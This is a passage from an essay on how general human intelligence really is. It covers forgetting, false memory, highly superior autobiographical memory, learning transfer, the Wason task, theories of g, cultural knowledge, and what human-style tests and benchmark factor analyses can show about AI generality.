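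Four people are a small sample, and nonsense syllables are close to the hardest material to remember because they connect with nothing the learner already knows. The results are good evidence for the shape of the forgetting curve, but they don't show how fast people forget meaningful knowledge, such as a nurse's knowledge of nursing.

### Remembering words that never appeared

People also remember things they never encountered. In 1995, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott built on earlier work by James Deese and published a procedure in which people study a list of related words. One such list includes "bed", "tired" and "wake", which all relate to "sleep", but not "sleep" itself. Many people later remember seeing "sleep", and according to *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, they often do so vividly and with high confidence.

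Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013), in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, used 20 lists of 15 words, each related to a theme word that was left out. Their 38 participants with ordinary memory recognised 65% of the words they had seen. They also "recognised" 71% of the missing theme words but only 25% of unrelated new words, so they had evidently remembered the theme of each list better than its words.

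This hardly matters for a shopping list, but it matters a great deal to a lawyer who remembers the usual late-payment clause in a contract that omits it.

### Thousands of pictures

The best evidence that people do remember details comes from pictures. *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which 14 people viewed pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours, without knowing which details would matter. They then saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they had seen before. They were right 92.5% of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose.

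Guessing alone would give 50% correct. If the participants knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 87% means they knew roughly 74% of the answers, since half of their guesses would be right. They would then have remembered about 1,850 of the 2,500 objects in considerable detail after seeing each one once.

Brady and colleagues warn against concluding that people have photographic memory. Almost all the objects belonged to different categories, which reduces confusion between them. When the pictures are alike, people seem to rely on incidental details. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* describes an experiment in which people recognised about 85% of 400 pictures of doors, but their accuracy fell by 20% when the researchers removed the details surrounding the doors.

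Choosing between two pictures also requires little information. Brady and colleagues estimated that a simple coding scheme could match their participants' results with 17.8 bits per object. For 2,500 objects that comes to 44,500 bits, about as much as three pages of plain text. The participants probably stored far more, but the test cannot show how much. It also tests recognition within hours, while a professional often has to recall the right detail years later without a set of options. So human memory can hold a great deal, and its weaknesses are mostly in exactness, duration and retrieval.

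### The cost of keeping several professions

Forgetting limits how much a person can know at one time, because old knowledge has to be refreshed. Suppose a profession takes 3,000 hours to learn, and someone studies for 2,400 hours a year for forty years. With perfect memory, this person could learn 32 professions, one every fifteen months.

Suppose that savings after a year without practice are 90%, so that restoring a profession takes a tenth of the original time. This is much higher than Ebbinghaus's 21% after a month, but professional knowledge is meaningful and well practised. Each profession then needs 300 hours of relearning a year, so maintaining eight takes all 2,400 hours and leaves no time to learn a ninth. In general, the maximum number of professions a person can maintain is the hours available per year divided by the hours of upkeep each profession needs per year.

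| Yearly upkeep, as a share of original learning time | Ceiling | Professions after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32 |
| 5% | 16 | About 14 |
| 10% | 8 | About 8 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |

The numbers are invented, and several of the assumptions lower the estimate of how many fields one person can keep ready for use. In reality, forgetting slows with time, professions overlap, and people who work in a field refresh much of their knowledge without studying. They can also use reference books, so a doctor who remembers that a drug interaction exists can look up the dose. But the model also leaves no time for doing any of the jobs, which raises the estimate. Even a modest rate of forgetting limits the number of fields a person can keep ready, and a longer life would not raise that limit much.

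### Whether forgetting helps people generalise

Towell suggests that a small working memory forces people to simplify. *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (Richards and Frankland, 2017) makes a similar but better-developed argument about long-term memory. It argues that the purpose of memory is to support good decisions, and that forgetting serves this purpose in two ways.

Forgetting removes outdated information. In one experiment, researchers trained mice to find a platform in a pool of water, then increased the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The mice forgot where the platform was. When the researchers moved it to the opposite side, these mice found it sooner than mice with intact memories. In a related experiment on pairing smells with places, forgetting helped only when the new pairs contradicted the old ones, so it did not make the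 animals better learners in general.

Forgetting also prevents overfitting, in which a model matches past data so closely that it predicts new data badly. Someone who memorised the exact pattern on every football they had seen would have no summary to apply to the next one. Remembering that footballs usually consist of interlocking pentagons and hexagons is more useful. Engineers do something similar when they shrink the connections in an artificial neural network during training. In rats, fear of a place where they received a shock normally spreads to other places over time, and blocking one mechanism of forgetting prevented that spread.

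There is better evidence that summaries help than that losing the details behind them helps. An address book can list a restaurant's old and new addresses with dates, so that its users can tell which is current. A rat that comes to fear every cage may have learned a useful rule, or may just have lost the ability to tell cages apart. The best rate of forgetting also depends on the environment. Richards and Frankland cite a model of decision-making in flies in which fast forgetting was best when rewards changed often and slow forgetting was best when they seldom changed. Human anatomy seldom changes, so by this reasoning a surgeon would benefit from forgetting it very slowly.

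### People who remember almost every day

Richards and Frankland support their argument with the case of Patient S., whom the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described as having a vast memory. Patient S. could forget something only by willing himself to, and he had trouble generalising from one instance to another. This is one unusual case, and something other than his memory may have caused that trouble.

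Since 2006 researchers have identified nearly a hundred people with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM), who can recall something from almost every day of their lives since childhood. When asked about October 19, 1987, one of them immediately replied that it was a Monday, the day the stock market crashed and the cellist Jacqueline du Pré died. Patihis and colleagues report that people with HSAM are right about 97% of the details that researchers can check.

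People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) do forget. LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, asked 27 people with HSAM and 20 others to describe particular days. The two groups gave similar numbers of details about the past week, though a two-minute limit for each day cut most of them short and may have hidden a difference. People with HSAM gave about 18 more details than the others for days a month earlier, and about 14 more for days ten years earlier. But people with HSAM also remembered much less after a month than after a week.

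The available tests do not suggest that people with highly superior autobiographical memory have a general handicap, although they should be bad at generalising if forgetting were essential for it. *A cognitive assessment of highly superior autobiographical memory* found modest advantages on a few tests of abilities such as attention and verbal fluency, and Cleary (2026), in *A case of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, notes that such people tend not to stand out on standard assessments. Remembering more does not seem to make them more inventive either, according to *Individuals with highly superior autobiographical memory do not show enhanced creative thinking* (Daviddi, Orwig and colleagues, 2022).

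The word-list results suggest more directly that better memory for detail did not come at the expense of the gist. The 20 people with HSAM whom Patihis and colleagues tested accepted 70% of the missing theme words, about the same share as the other participants, so they had extracted the theme of each list just as readily. They also recognised more of the real words, 77% against 65%.

This evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies, none of which had the stated aim of studying generalisation. HSAM is also mainly memory for a person's own experiences. It doesn't help much with memorising material in a laboratory, or presumably with memorising a legal code. It can also be a burden. The first person identified with HSAM called the remembering "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting",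 and many people with HSAM have obsessive tendencies. The findings count against the strong claim that people must lose details to generalise, but not against the weaker claim that some forgetting helps a brain that cannot easily mark its memories as out of date.

### Lasting memory in AI systems

A computer can in principle keep both a summary and the details, because it can store them separately. Its files are exact, last indefinitely and cost almost nothing to maintain. But AI systems have had difficulty learning from experience in a way that lasts, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework.

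A language model acquires most of its knowledge in training, which sets the strengths of its internal connections. These strengths normally stay fixed while people use the model. Developers can train it further on new material, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which storing new knowledge damages old skills. A network that is learning Finnish can quickly lose its French, whereas people forget a language slowly when they stop speaking it.

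Most designers therefore leave the model unchanged and give it an external memory store. The system writes notes or saves past conversations, then searches them and puts whatever looks relevant into the context window. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, concludes that such methods substantially improve how well systems retain and retrieve information over long tasks, but that memory remains "largely external to the model". It also finds that systems often fail to update everything that depends on a changed fact. For example, an assistant might record that a supplier has moved to another city but keep using delivery times it worked out from the old address.

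Several of the systems in the survey are years old, so the survey is a better guide to the kinds of solution than to how well the strongest models of late 2026 perform. GPT-6 Astra can work alone for several days, so it must have some effective way of keeping track. But saving a record of a task is different from becoming better at the next one. A trainee who has dealt with a hundred angry customers usually handles the next one more skilfully, without consulting notes. An AI system with a file of the same conversations has perfect fidelity in one sense, but it improves only if it can find the right lessons in the file and apply them.

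Whether this difference matters depends on the job. Someone who maintains a system's notes can correct them in a minute and copy them to a thousand other systems, which no one can do with a trainee's experience.

### Fewer fields or slower work

Inexact memory greatly reduces human breadth if a definition of generality counts what people can do now, because nobody can keep more than a small part of human expertise ready for use. It reduces breadth little if the definition counts what people could learn, as Chollet's does, because forgetting rules out almost no single profession, and the person limited to eight professions could have chosen a different eight.

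Within one field, inexact memory mostly makes people slower. Suppose a mathematician is checking a proof of 3,000 steps, each of which relies on two earlier results. If the mathematician remembered 99% of these 6,000 references correctly, about 60 would still be wrong, and any of them could hide a false step. The mathematician can still check the proof properly by looking up every reference, but at two minutes each, this would take 200 hours, or five working weeks.

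But people look something up only when they have a reason to. A lawyer who reads clause 2,900 of a code, having forgotten that clause 40 contradicts it, has no reason to turn back. Likewise, a chemist who has forgotten a geology paper read twenty years ago has no reason to check it for the solution to a current problem. Search software can help if the chemist thinks of the right question, and an AI system that reads both the problem and the geology paper may not need that question. In these cases, forgetting does more than waste time, because people can miss a solution they once knew without ever realizing it.

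## Domain-specific skills and how far they transfer

The argument that people are only weakly general depends on human competence being largely a collection of skills that each serve one domain. Some of these skills evolved, such as recognising faces, and others come from training, such as reading X-rays. This would help explain why people often fail to use what they know even when they remember it well.

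Psychologists call it transfer when learning one task improves performance on another. Transfer is near if the two tasks are similar and far if they have little in common, though the difference is a matter of degree. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of analytic geometry, which should help a student with calculus because the subjects overlap, whereas there is no clear reason why learning Latin sentence structure should help.

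The amount of transfer affects how many fields a person can learn in a lifetime. If a field takes 3,000 hours to learn, ten unrelated fields take 30,000 hours. If what the learner already knew made each field take a tenth less time than the one before, all ten would take about 19,500 hours.

### What feels easy and what is hard to program

Moravec thought evolution explained his paradox, in which walking has been harder to program than chess. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning is recent, so human brains are far better adapted to the older tasks. Someone who catches a cup as it slides off a table picks it out from the background, predicts its path and coordinates dozens of muscles in a fraction of a second, without noticing any effort. The same person may struggle to multiply 17 by 24, which is easy for a computer.

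The paradox supports the premise because the brain's machinery for seeing doesn't seem to be available for anything else. A person's brain does an enormous amount of computation to recognise a cup, but the person can't use that computing power for arithmetic.

Part of the paradox may have a simpler explanation. Programmers could write down the rules of multiplication but not the rules people use to recognise a cup, because nobody can state them. Systems that learn from examples don't need stated rules, and they have become much better at images and speech. The two explanations are compatible, since evolved skills may be hard to describe because they work without conscious effort.

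*Copernican revolutions of the mind* (Togelius, 2021) describes tasks that are easy for computers and nearly impossible for people, such as searching databases, finding the prime factors of large numbers and finding shortest paths through networks. Togelius, an AI researcher, doubts that any amount of training would enable a person to build decision trees as complex as those a simple 1980s computer could build. He suspects that the unaided mind can perform only a small percentage of all cognitive tasks, but says this is just a guess, partly because nobody has a good definition of a cognitive task.

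### The same logic in two settings

The psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, introduced in 1966, shows how much reasoning can depend on the subject matter. In one version, the test-taker is a school clerk who must check that every student with a D rating has documents marked with code 3. Each of four cards represents one student, with the rating on one side and the code on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7, and the test-taker must choose only the cards that could reveal a mistake. The right answer is D and 7, because only a D with a code other than 3 breaks the rule. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3, although the 3 card cannot break the rule whatever rating is on its other side.

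The task is much easier if the test-taker plays a bouncer who must check that everyone drinking beer is over 20, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most people realise that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, which is logically the same answer. Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* gives success rates of 10–20% for a version with letters and numbers and over 75% for one with a realistic setting.

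Memories of under-age drinkers might explain the difference. To test this, Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, used rules that no participant could have met before. One was that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava was a rationed privilege that men had to earn. In another, men with tattoos simply lived in a different place and perhaps ate what was available there. Each experiment had 24 Harvard students, who solved four problems each. The contract was a social law in the first experiment and a private bargain in the second. The table shows how many students chose the two logically correct cards:

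| Problem | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar rule, social contract | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar rule, plain description | 21% | 25% |
| Abstract rule | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar rule about transport | 46% | 38% |

These results could also mean that social stories help people think logically. Cosmides tested this by reversing the rule to say that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root. The logical answer is now to check the man with a tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava. Someone looking for cheats would still check the man who is eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. In two further experiments, 67% and 75% of students looked for cheats, and only one of the 48 gave the logical answer.

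Cosmides concluded that people evolved mental procedures specialised for social exchange. Cooperation for mutual benefit cannot evolve in a species whose members don't notice when others take a benefit without giving anything in return, so a procedure for detecting cheats would have been useful. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993) replicated the finding that people do better on social contract problems, in four experiments with 760 people, and examined what causes it.

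The explanation is more controversial than the effect. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn a general schema for permission from everyday life. They found that 61% of people solved a version about taking an unspecified action after meeting an unspecified condition, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objects that only the permission problem explained its rule twice. *A cheater-detection module?* attributes the effect to the difference between rules about what happens and rules about what must happen. But the word "must" can't be enough, because few people solved Cosmides's abstract rule about how a clerk must mark documents. Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people choose whichever cards seem relevant given how they understand the rule. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) defend specialised procedures against this account.

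The premise about human skill doesn't depend on which account is right. People who had mastered this logical rule as a general tool would apply it to school records as reliably as to beer. But the accounts imply different things about how much people can improve. A procedure that evolved for spotting cheats might be hard to extend. A learned schema for permission already covers everything from library cards to building regulations, and people might learn other schemas as broad.

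### What training improves

Sala and colleagues combined the results of earlier meta-analyses to find out whether practice at a demanding activity strengthens the mind in general. If it does, chess lessons should help with mathematics. The analysis covered memory training, chess and music lessons, video games, and games that combine mental and physical exercise, with 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people in total.

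Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. The gain fell to 0.19 when Sala and colleagues included only studies in which the comparison group also did something mentally demanding, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A gain of 0.19 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

Far transfer was small before the same two corrections and zero after them, whatever the type of training or the age of the participants. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, found similar results across 50 studies of a commercial memory programme, with effects on attention and other abilities close to zero. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, call the overall conclusion "crystal-clear", but *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* describes far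 transfer as "still hotly debated". Some researchers think the averages hide real benefits for particular people or programmes, but the lack of variation in Sala and colleagues' corrected results counts against this.

The studies typically had only about 20 people in each group, and the meta-analysis measured gains only at the end of training. They are good evidence that a course of chess or memory exercises doesn't make people better at reasoning, but much weaker evidence about the effects of ten years of schooling.

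Transfer studies also test something narrower than the ability to learn. Someone whose skill at chess doesn't help them with French can still learn French. And if training fails to improve general ability, that doesn't show that no such ability exists. Exercise doesn't make adults taller, but people still differ in height. Sala and colleagues themselves say that some people excel in several fields because they learn and process information faster than others, rather than because skill in one field carries over to the next.

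### A solution people knew but did not use

Transfer can also mean using a known solution on a new problem, which requires no increase in general ability. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this with a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength destroys only the tumour. Without help, 8% of people found this solution.

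Other participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so the general sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. When Gick and Holyoak told people to use the story, 76% found at least part of the solution to the doctor's problem.

They next tested what people would do without that instruction. In the fourth experiment, students memorised three stories, supposedly for a test of recall, and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who weren't told, only 3 solved it, and 2 of those gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't thought of the stories. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

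In a fifth experiment, participants had only the fortress story to remember, and 41% of those who read it before starting the problem solved it before any hint. Others read the story partway through working on the problem, but were no more likely to notice the connection. Across both groups, the share who had solved the problem rose from 43% before the hint to 76% afterwards. These results come from small samples and a single puzzle, but *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* (Bauernschmidt) replicated the benefit of a hint.

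The hint didn't say which story to use or how, so people must have worked out the correspondence between soldiers and rays themselves. They could apply a solution from warfare to a field as distant as medicine, but without a hint they often didn't notice that they had one. Skills and knowledge may therefore apply more widely than people's unprompted behaviour suggests. A colleague or teacher can supply the hint. People may also need it less after seeing several examples, because comparing examples can produce a general rule that is easier to apply than any one of them (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989).

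### What g measures

The main evidence against the idea that the mind is made up only of separate skills is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman, who discovered this in 1904, took it as a sign of general intelligence, or g. In *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*, for example, Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) calculated g from six kinds of test given to students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England.

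The calculation starts with the correlation between each pair of tests. All 15 were positive, from 0.10 to 0.66. Factor analysis then gives each test a number, called its loading, so that multiplying the loadings of any two tests comes as close as possible to the correlation between them. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that goes with g:

| Test | Loading | Share of variation |
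|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzles | 0.83 | 69% |
| Rotating shapes in the mind | 0.73 | 53% |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.65 | 42% |
| Learning associations between words | 0.35 | 12% |
| Speed | 0.34 | 12% |
| Working memory | 0.31 | 10% |

For pattern puzzles and verbal reasoning, the loadings predict a correlation of 0.83 × 0.65 = 0.54, and the actual correlation was 0.50. One factor therefore summarises that relationship quite well.

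Kaufman and colleagues report that the first factor accounted for 41.8% of the variation in all six scores. The last column of the table averages 33%, because the 41.8% includes some variation that the tests do not share. With only the first three tests, the reported figure rises to 69.9%. The percentage of mental ability that g is said to explain therefore depends on the choice of tests as well as the method.

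The tests may be correlated because they all use some general ability, but the shared cause could also be something other than an ability. Older cars in a fleet tend to have worse brakes, lights and engines, so the quality of these parts is correlated even though brakes do nothing for the lights. Harmful mutations or problems in development could similarly affect many separate mental mechanisms at once, so g could exist even in a mind made entirely of specialised parts.

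Mutualism, a theory that Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, explains correlations between abilities without a common cause. It proposes that abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument. Suppose that each of two abilities ends up equal to its own starting potential plus 0.3 times the other ability. If the starting potentials are unrelated but vary equally, the final abilities have a correlation of 2 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55.

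Process-overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, says that test scores are correlated because each test uses several mental processes and different tests share some of them, especially the ones that control attention. This overlap can produce a single factor even if no process is common to all the tests. Suppose that processes A, B and C are unrelated, and that one test depends equally on A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C. Every pair of tests shares one process, so every correlation is 0.5. Factor analysis would find a single factor that has a loading of 0.71 on each test and accounts for half the variation in scores.

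The evidence favours several processes contributing to intelligence over one. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009) found that associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed, which would be surprising if a single process lay behind all three predictors. But several processes can also make a mind general if each is used across many domains. Attention control, for example, helps with geometry, cooking and legal argument, even if it is only one of the abilities each requires.

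No theory of g can show how general human intelligence is, because g describes differences between people. If everyone had the same excellent ability to learn new things, that ability would contribute nothing to the correlations between people's test scores. It would still distinguish people from chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky emphasises when he compares the two species.

### Specialised modules or general mechanisms

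Evolutionary psychologists have tended to see the mind as many modules, each evolved to solve one recurring problem, such as spotting cheats or choosing a mate. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby doubt that general mechanisms could achieve much, and wrote that such mechanisms achieve generality "only at the price of broad ineptitude". They argue that a mechanism with no built-in knowledge would have endless possible actions to choose from and no way to identify the ones that matter. But people also solve problems that their prehistoric ancestors never had, such as flying an aeroplane or filling in a tax return.

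Cosmides and Tooby call the ability to solve new problems improvisational intelligence, and suggest that it arises from bundling many specialised mechanisms together. Kanazawa, in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, objects that they do not explain how the bundling works. He proposes instead that general intelligence is itself a module, which evolved for rare emergencies such as a lightning fire, a severe drought or a flash flood. In his view, it has become important everywhere only because nearly everything in modern life is new in evolutionary terms. He therefore predicts that intelligent people will do better on evolutionarily new problems but have no advantage on ancient ones, such as detecting cheats.

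Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, agree that the mind has specialized modules but think it also has general mechanisms. One objection is that a general mechanism would have endless possible actions to choose from. They reply that motives narrow the choice. A hungry child doesn't need a built-in method of getting food, because hunger limits the relevant options and its relief shows which ones worked. The child can ask a parent, copy someone else or invent a plan. On their account, general mechanisms can evolve because evolved motives set goals without fixing how to reach them.

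Some of this disagreement is about prehistoric climate. Kanazawa describes the Pleistocene, when humans evolved, as a period of "extraordinary constancy" in which generation after generation hunted and gathered on the African savanna. Chiappe and MacDonald cite European pollen records that show repeated, irregular shifts between moist forest and cold steppe, some within decades. If conditions changed that much, flexible problem solving would have been useful far more often than in the occasional fire or flood. However, European pollen is only indirect evidence about the savanna.

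Chiappe and MacDonald also describe an experiment with ravens by the biologist Bernd Heinrich. He hung meat from a perch on a long string, and some ravens got it by repeatedly pulling up a length of string with the beak and holding it down with a foot. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence was new, and it appeared suddenly rather than through gradual trial and error. It could be an example of general problem solving or of the bundling that Cosmides and Tooby describe, which suggests that the two ideas are more similar than they sound.

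Kanazawa's prediction is easier to test. Kaufman and colleagues gave 112 of the Cambridge students a computerised selection task with 14 scenarios of five cards each. Students had four seconds to respond to each card. Some rules were about social exchange, such as having to buy Joe a drink at the bar if you ordered beer at dinner. Others were about avoiding danger, such as wearing a wetsuit to surf in cold water, and the rest were arbitrary, such as keeping diet soda in purple containers. If Kanazawa is right, g should help only with the arbitrary rules.

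| Type of rule | Correlation of accuracy with g | Reliability of the scores | Correlation corrected for reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Avoiding danger | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Social exchange | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The last column divides each correlation by the square root of the reliability, to adjust for some scores containing more luck than others. With or without this correction, g was related to all three types of reasoning, and the relationship was no weaker for social exchange than for the other two. This contradicts Kanazawa's prediction, at least for this task and this group of able students.

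The students also reasoned much more accurately about social exchange and danger than about arbitrary rules, so the study supports specialised skills too. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that specialised and general mechanisms work together. That is the most reasonable reading of the evidence, and it weakens the premise that each human skill serves one domain, because people use some of the same abilities for all these kinds of problem.

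### Culture and the division of labour

A person may seem more general than they are because other people have already solved most of their problems. Togelius admits that he cannot dance the tango, repair jet engines or put a breathing tube into a patient. Other people can do these things, but any one person can do only a tiny fraction of what humanity as a whole can.

Togelius thinks people overlook the limits of their adaptability because they have built a world that suits them. Designers have made airports, cars and payment machines easy to use for someone with ordinary abilities, so travellers who can order coffee or rent a car at almost any airport may feel more adaptable than they are. Togelius also cites *The Knowledge Illusion*, in which Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach argue that people understand little about the machines and systems around them. In several studies, people greatly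 overestimated how well they understood zippers, bicycles and toilets.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the human species owes its success mainly to knowledge that groups build up over generations, and much less to individual intelligence. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people's foods included nardoo, a fern whose spore cases are toxic without careful preparation. The explorers ate it without following all the steps and grew weaker however much they ate. Burke and Wills died, and their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

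A general intelligence should be able to solve a new problem like finding food, and the explorers had weeks to work on it. But they couldn't tell from the nardoo plant which steps of the preparation mattered, and hungry people have little time to experiment. The Yandruwandha didn't need to know why the steps worked, as long as each generation copied them accurately. The case shows how little a person can work out alone in a short time, though three starving men are not a fair sample of human problem solving.

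Defenders of human generality can reply that only a general learner could absorb such a culture. No one evolved to repair jet engines, but with the right upbringing a child from any society could learn to repair them, or to prepare nardoo. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn trades. Culture therefore can't replace general learning ability, because it depends on learners who can acquire almost any part of it.

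The reply is convincing as a comparison with other animals but weaker as a claim about all useful problems, because people have adapted culture to human learners just as they have adapted airports to travellers. Multiplying with Roman numerals is awkward, but the decimal system reduces multiplication to a table of small products and a rule for carrying, which most ten-year-olds can learn. Children who learn it can do more than Roman children could without being more intelligent. Skills that nobody has found a way to teach are lost, which is partly why people can learn the skills that remain.

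New discoveries are a better test, because no one has yet made them easy to learn. People worked out quantum mechanics even though it matches nothing in their evolutionary past and bewildered even its discoverers. That is hard to explain if people are skilled only in domains they evolved or trained for. But the work took many physicists several decades and relied on mathematics that others had developed over centuries. It is therefore better evidence that a scientific community has general intelligence than that any one physicist does.

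## What tests designed for people can show about a machine's generality

If people are only weakly general, a test made up of human tasks can show how much of the human range a machine covers, but not how general the machine is. Even measuring that coverage takes care, because a question that reveals a lot about a person may reveal little about a machine.

### The tasks that tests leave out

Intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do. Yampolskiy quotes Chollet, who says that including tasks beyond human ability "would be pointless". Psychologists use the tests to compare people, and a question that everyone fails adds nothing to anyone's score. Yampolskiy also quotes Matthew Barnett, who says that people may not know which mental abilities they are bad at. Yampolskiy compares researchers to a drunkard who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there.

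A test made up of tasks people can learn doesn't measure what a machine can do beyond those tasks, so a more general machine can score lower than a less general one. Suppose there are 1,000 useful tasks, people can learn 300 of them, and a test samples from those 300. Machine A can do exactly those 300 tasks, and machine B can do them and 500 others, but both score 100%. Machine C can do 270 of the 300 and 600 others. It scores only 90%, although it can do nearly three times as many tasks as machine A.

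Harder questions don't remove this limit. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) presents Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions "at the frontier of human knowledge" in dozens of subjects. Its creators wanted a harder test because language models had scored above 90% on popular older ones. A machine with full marks would probably outscore every individual, since nobody is an expert in dozens of subjects. But the exam needs an answer key, so somebody must already know the answer to each question.

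Questions that everyone gets right are also useless for ranking people, so designers have little reason to include them. An intelligence test for adults doesn't usually ask how many mugs are in a photograph. This omission is harmless with people, because anyone who can solve a difficult pattern puzzle can almost certainly count mugs. That inference may not hold for machines, so the test can miss their failures on the easiest tasks as well as the hardest.

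### Digit span in people and in computers

Digit span is the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once. Psychologists care about it because people who can remember longer lists tend to reason somewhat better, although tests that combine remembering with other mental work predict reasoning more strongly.

A computer can store a million digits without error. Suppose that people can remember 7 digits on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that this digit span correlates with reasoning at 0.35. A person with a span of 9 is two standard deviations above average, so the best guess is that their reasoning is 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 standard deviations above average, or at about the 76th percentile. The same calculation puts the computer's reasoning about 350,000 standard deviations above average, even if it can do nothing but store digits.

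The calculation fails because the correlation was found in people, whose memory for digits and reasoning depend on the same brain, and probably on some of the same processes, such as control of attention. A memory chip has no such connection to reasoning. The prediction can fail even for a person who trains for the test. SF, a student who raised his digit span from 7 to 79, could still remember only about six consonants, so his digit score no longer indicated how good his memory was in general. A developer who trains a model on many test-like questions can likewise make its score a poor indicator of its general ability.

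The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) apply this reasoning to IQ tests in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Language models can already score above the human average on these tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask whether this establishes human-level AGI and answer "Of course not." Skill at IQ-test puzzles may go with a wider set of abilities, but researchers have found that connection "in one species", humans. As early as the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY could solve geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests but could do nothing else.

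A test designed for people could still be valid for machines if researchers showed independently that machines with high scores on it also do well at other tasks. They would have to compare many models on many tests, as Spearman did with people.

### Whether AI scores share a common factor

Two studies have looked for a single general factor in language models' test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the earlier one, in which Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. A single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with a typical 40–60% in people. Ilić and Gignac thought the factor reflected achievement more than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little evidence that the models could reason about new problems.

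Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science), a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

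Much of the correlation between AI models' scores on different tests could come from progress over time, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Height, vocabulary and running speed would similarly be strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15, because older children are ahead on each. The correlations would be much weaker among ten-year-olds.

Krakauer dealt with this in two ways. One was to fit a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyse only how far each model lay above or below the line. The other was to compare models released within a few months of one another:

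| Models compared, on five benchmarks | Number | Share of variation due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

A strong common factor remains after allowing for progress. Krakauer attributes the fall in its share from 92% to 77% to specialisation. At first, all the laboratories built larger versions of much the same design, but later they began to try different designs and train models specifically for programming. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell further, to 64%, for models released after September 2024. But that figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that it cannot confirm a second factor.

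The earlier fall is also uncertain, because each period has only seven models. It could also have happened because average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, the real differences between them shrink, while random error may not. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with a real variance of 90 and an error variance of 10. Their correlation will be 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90. If the real variance falls to 30 and the error variance stays at 10, the correlation falls to 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, even though no model has become more specialised.

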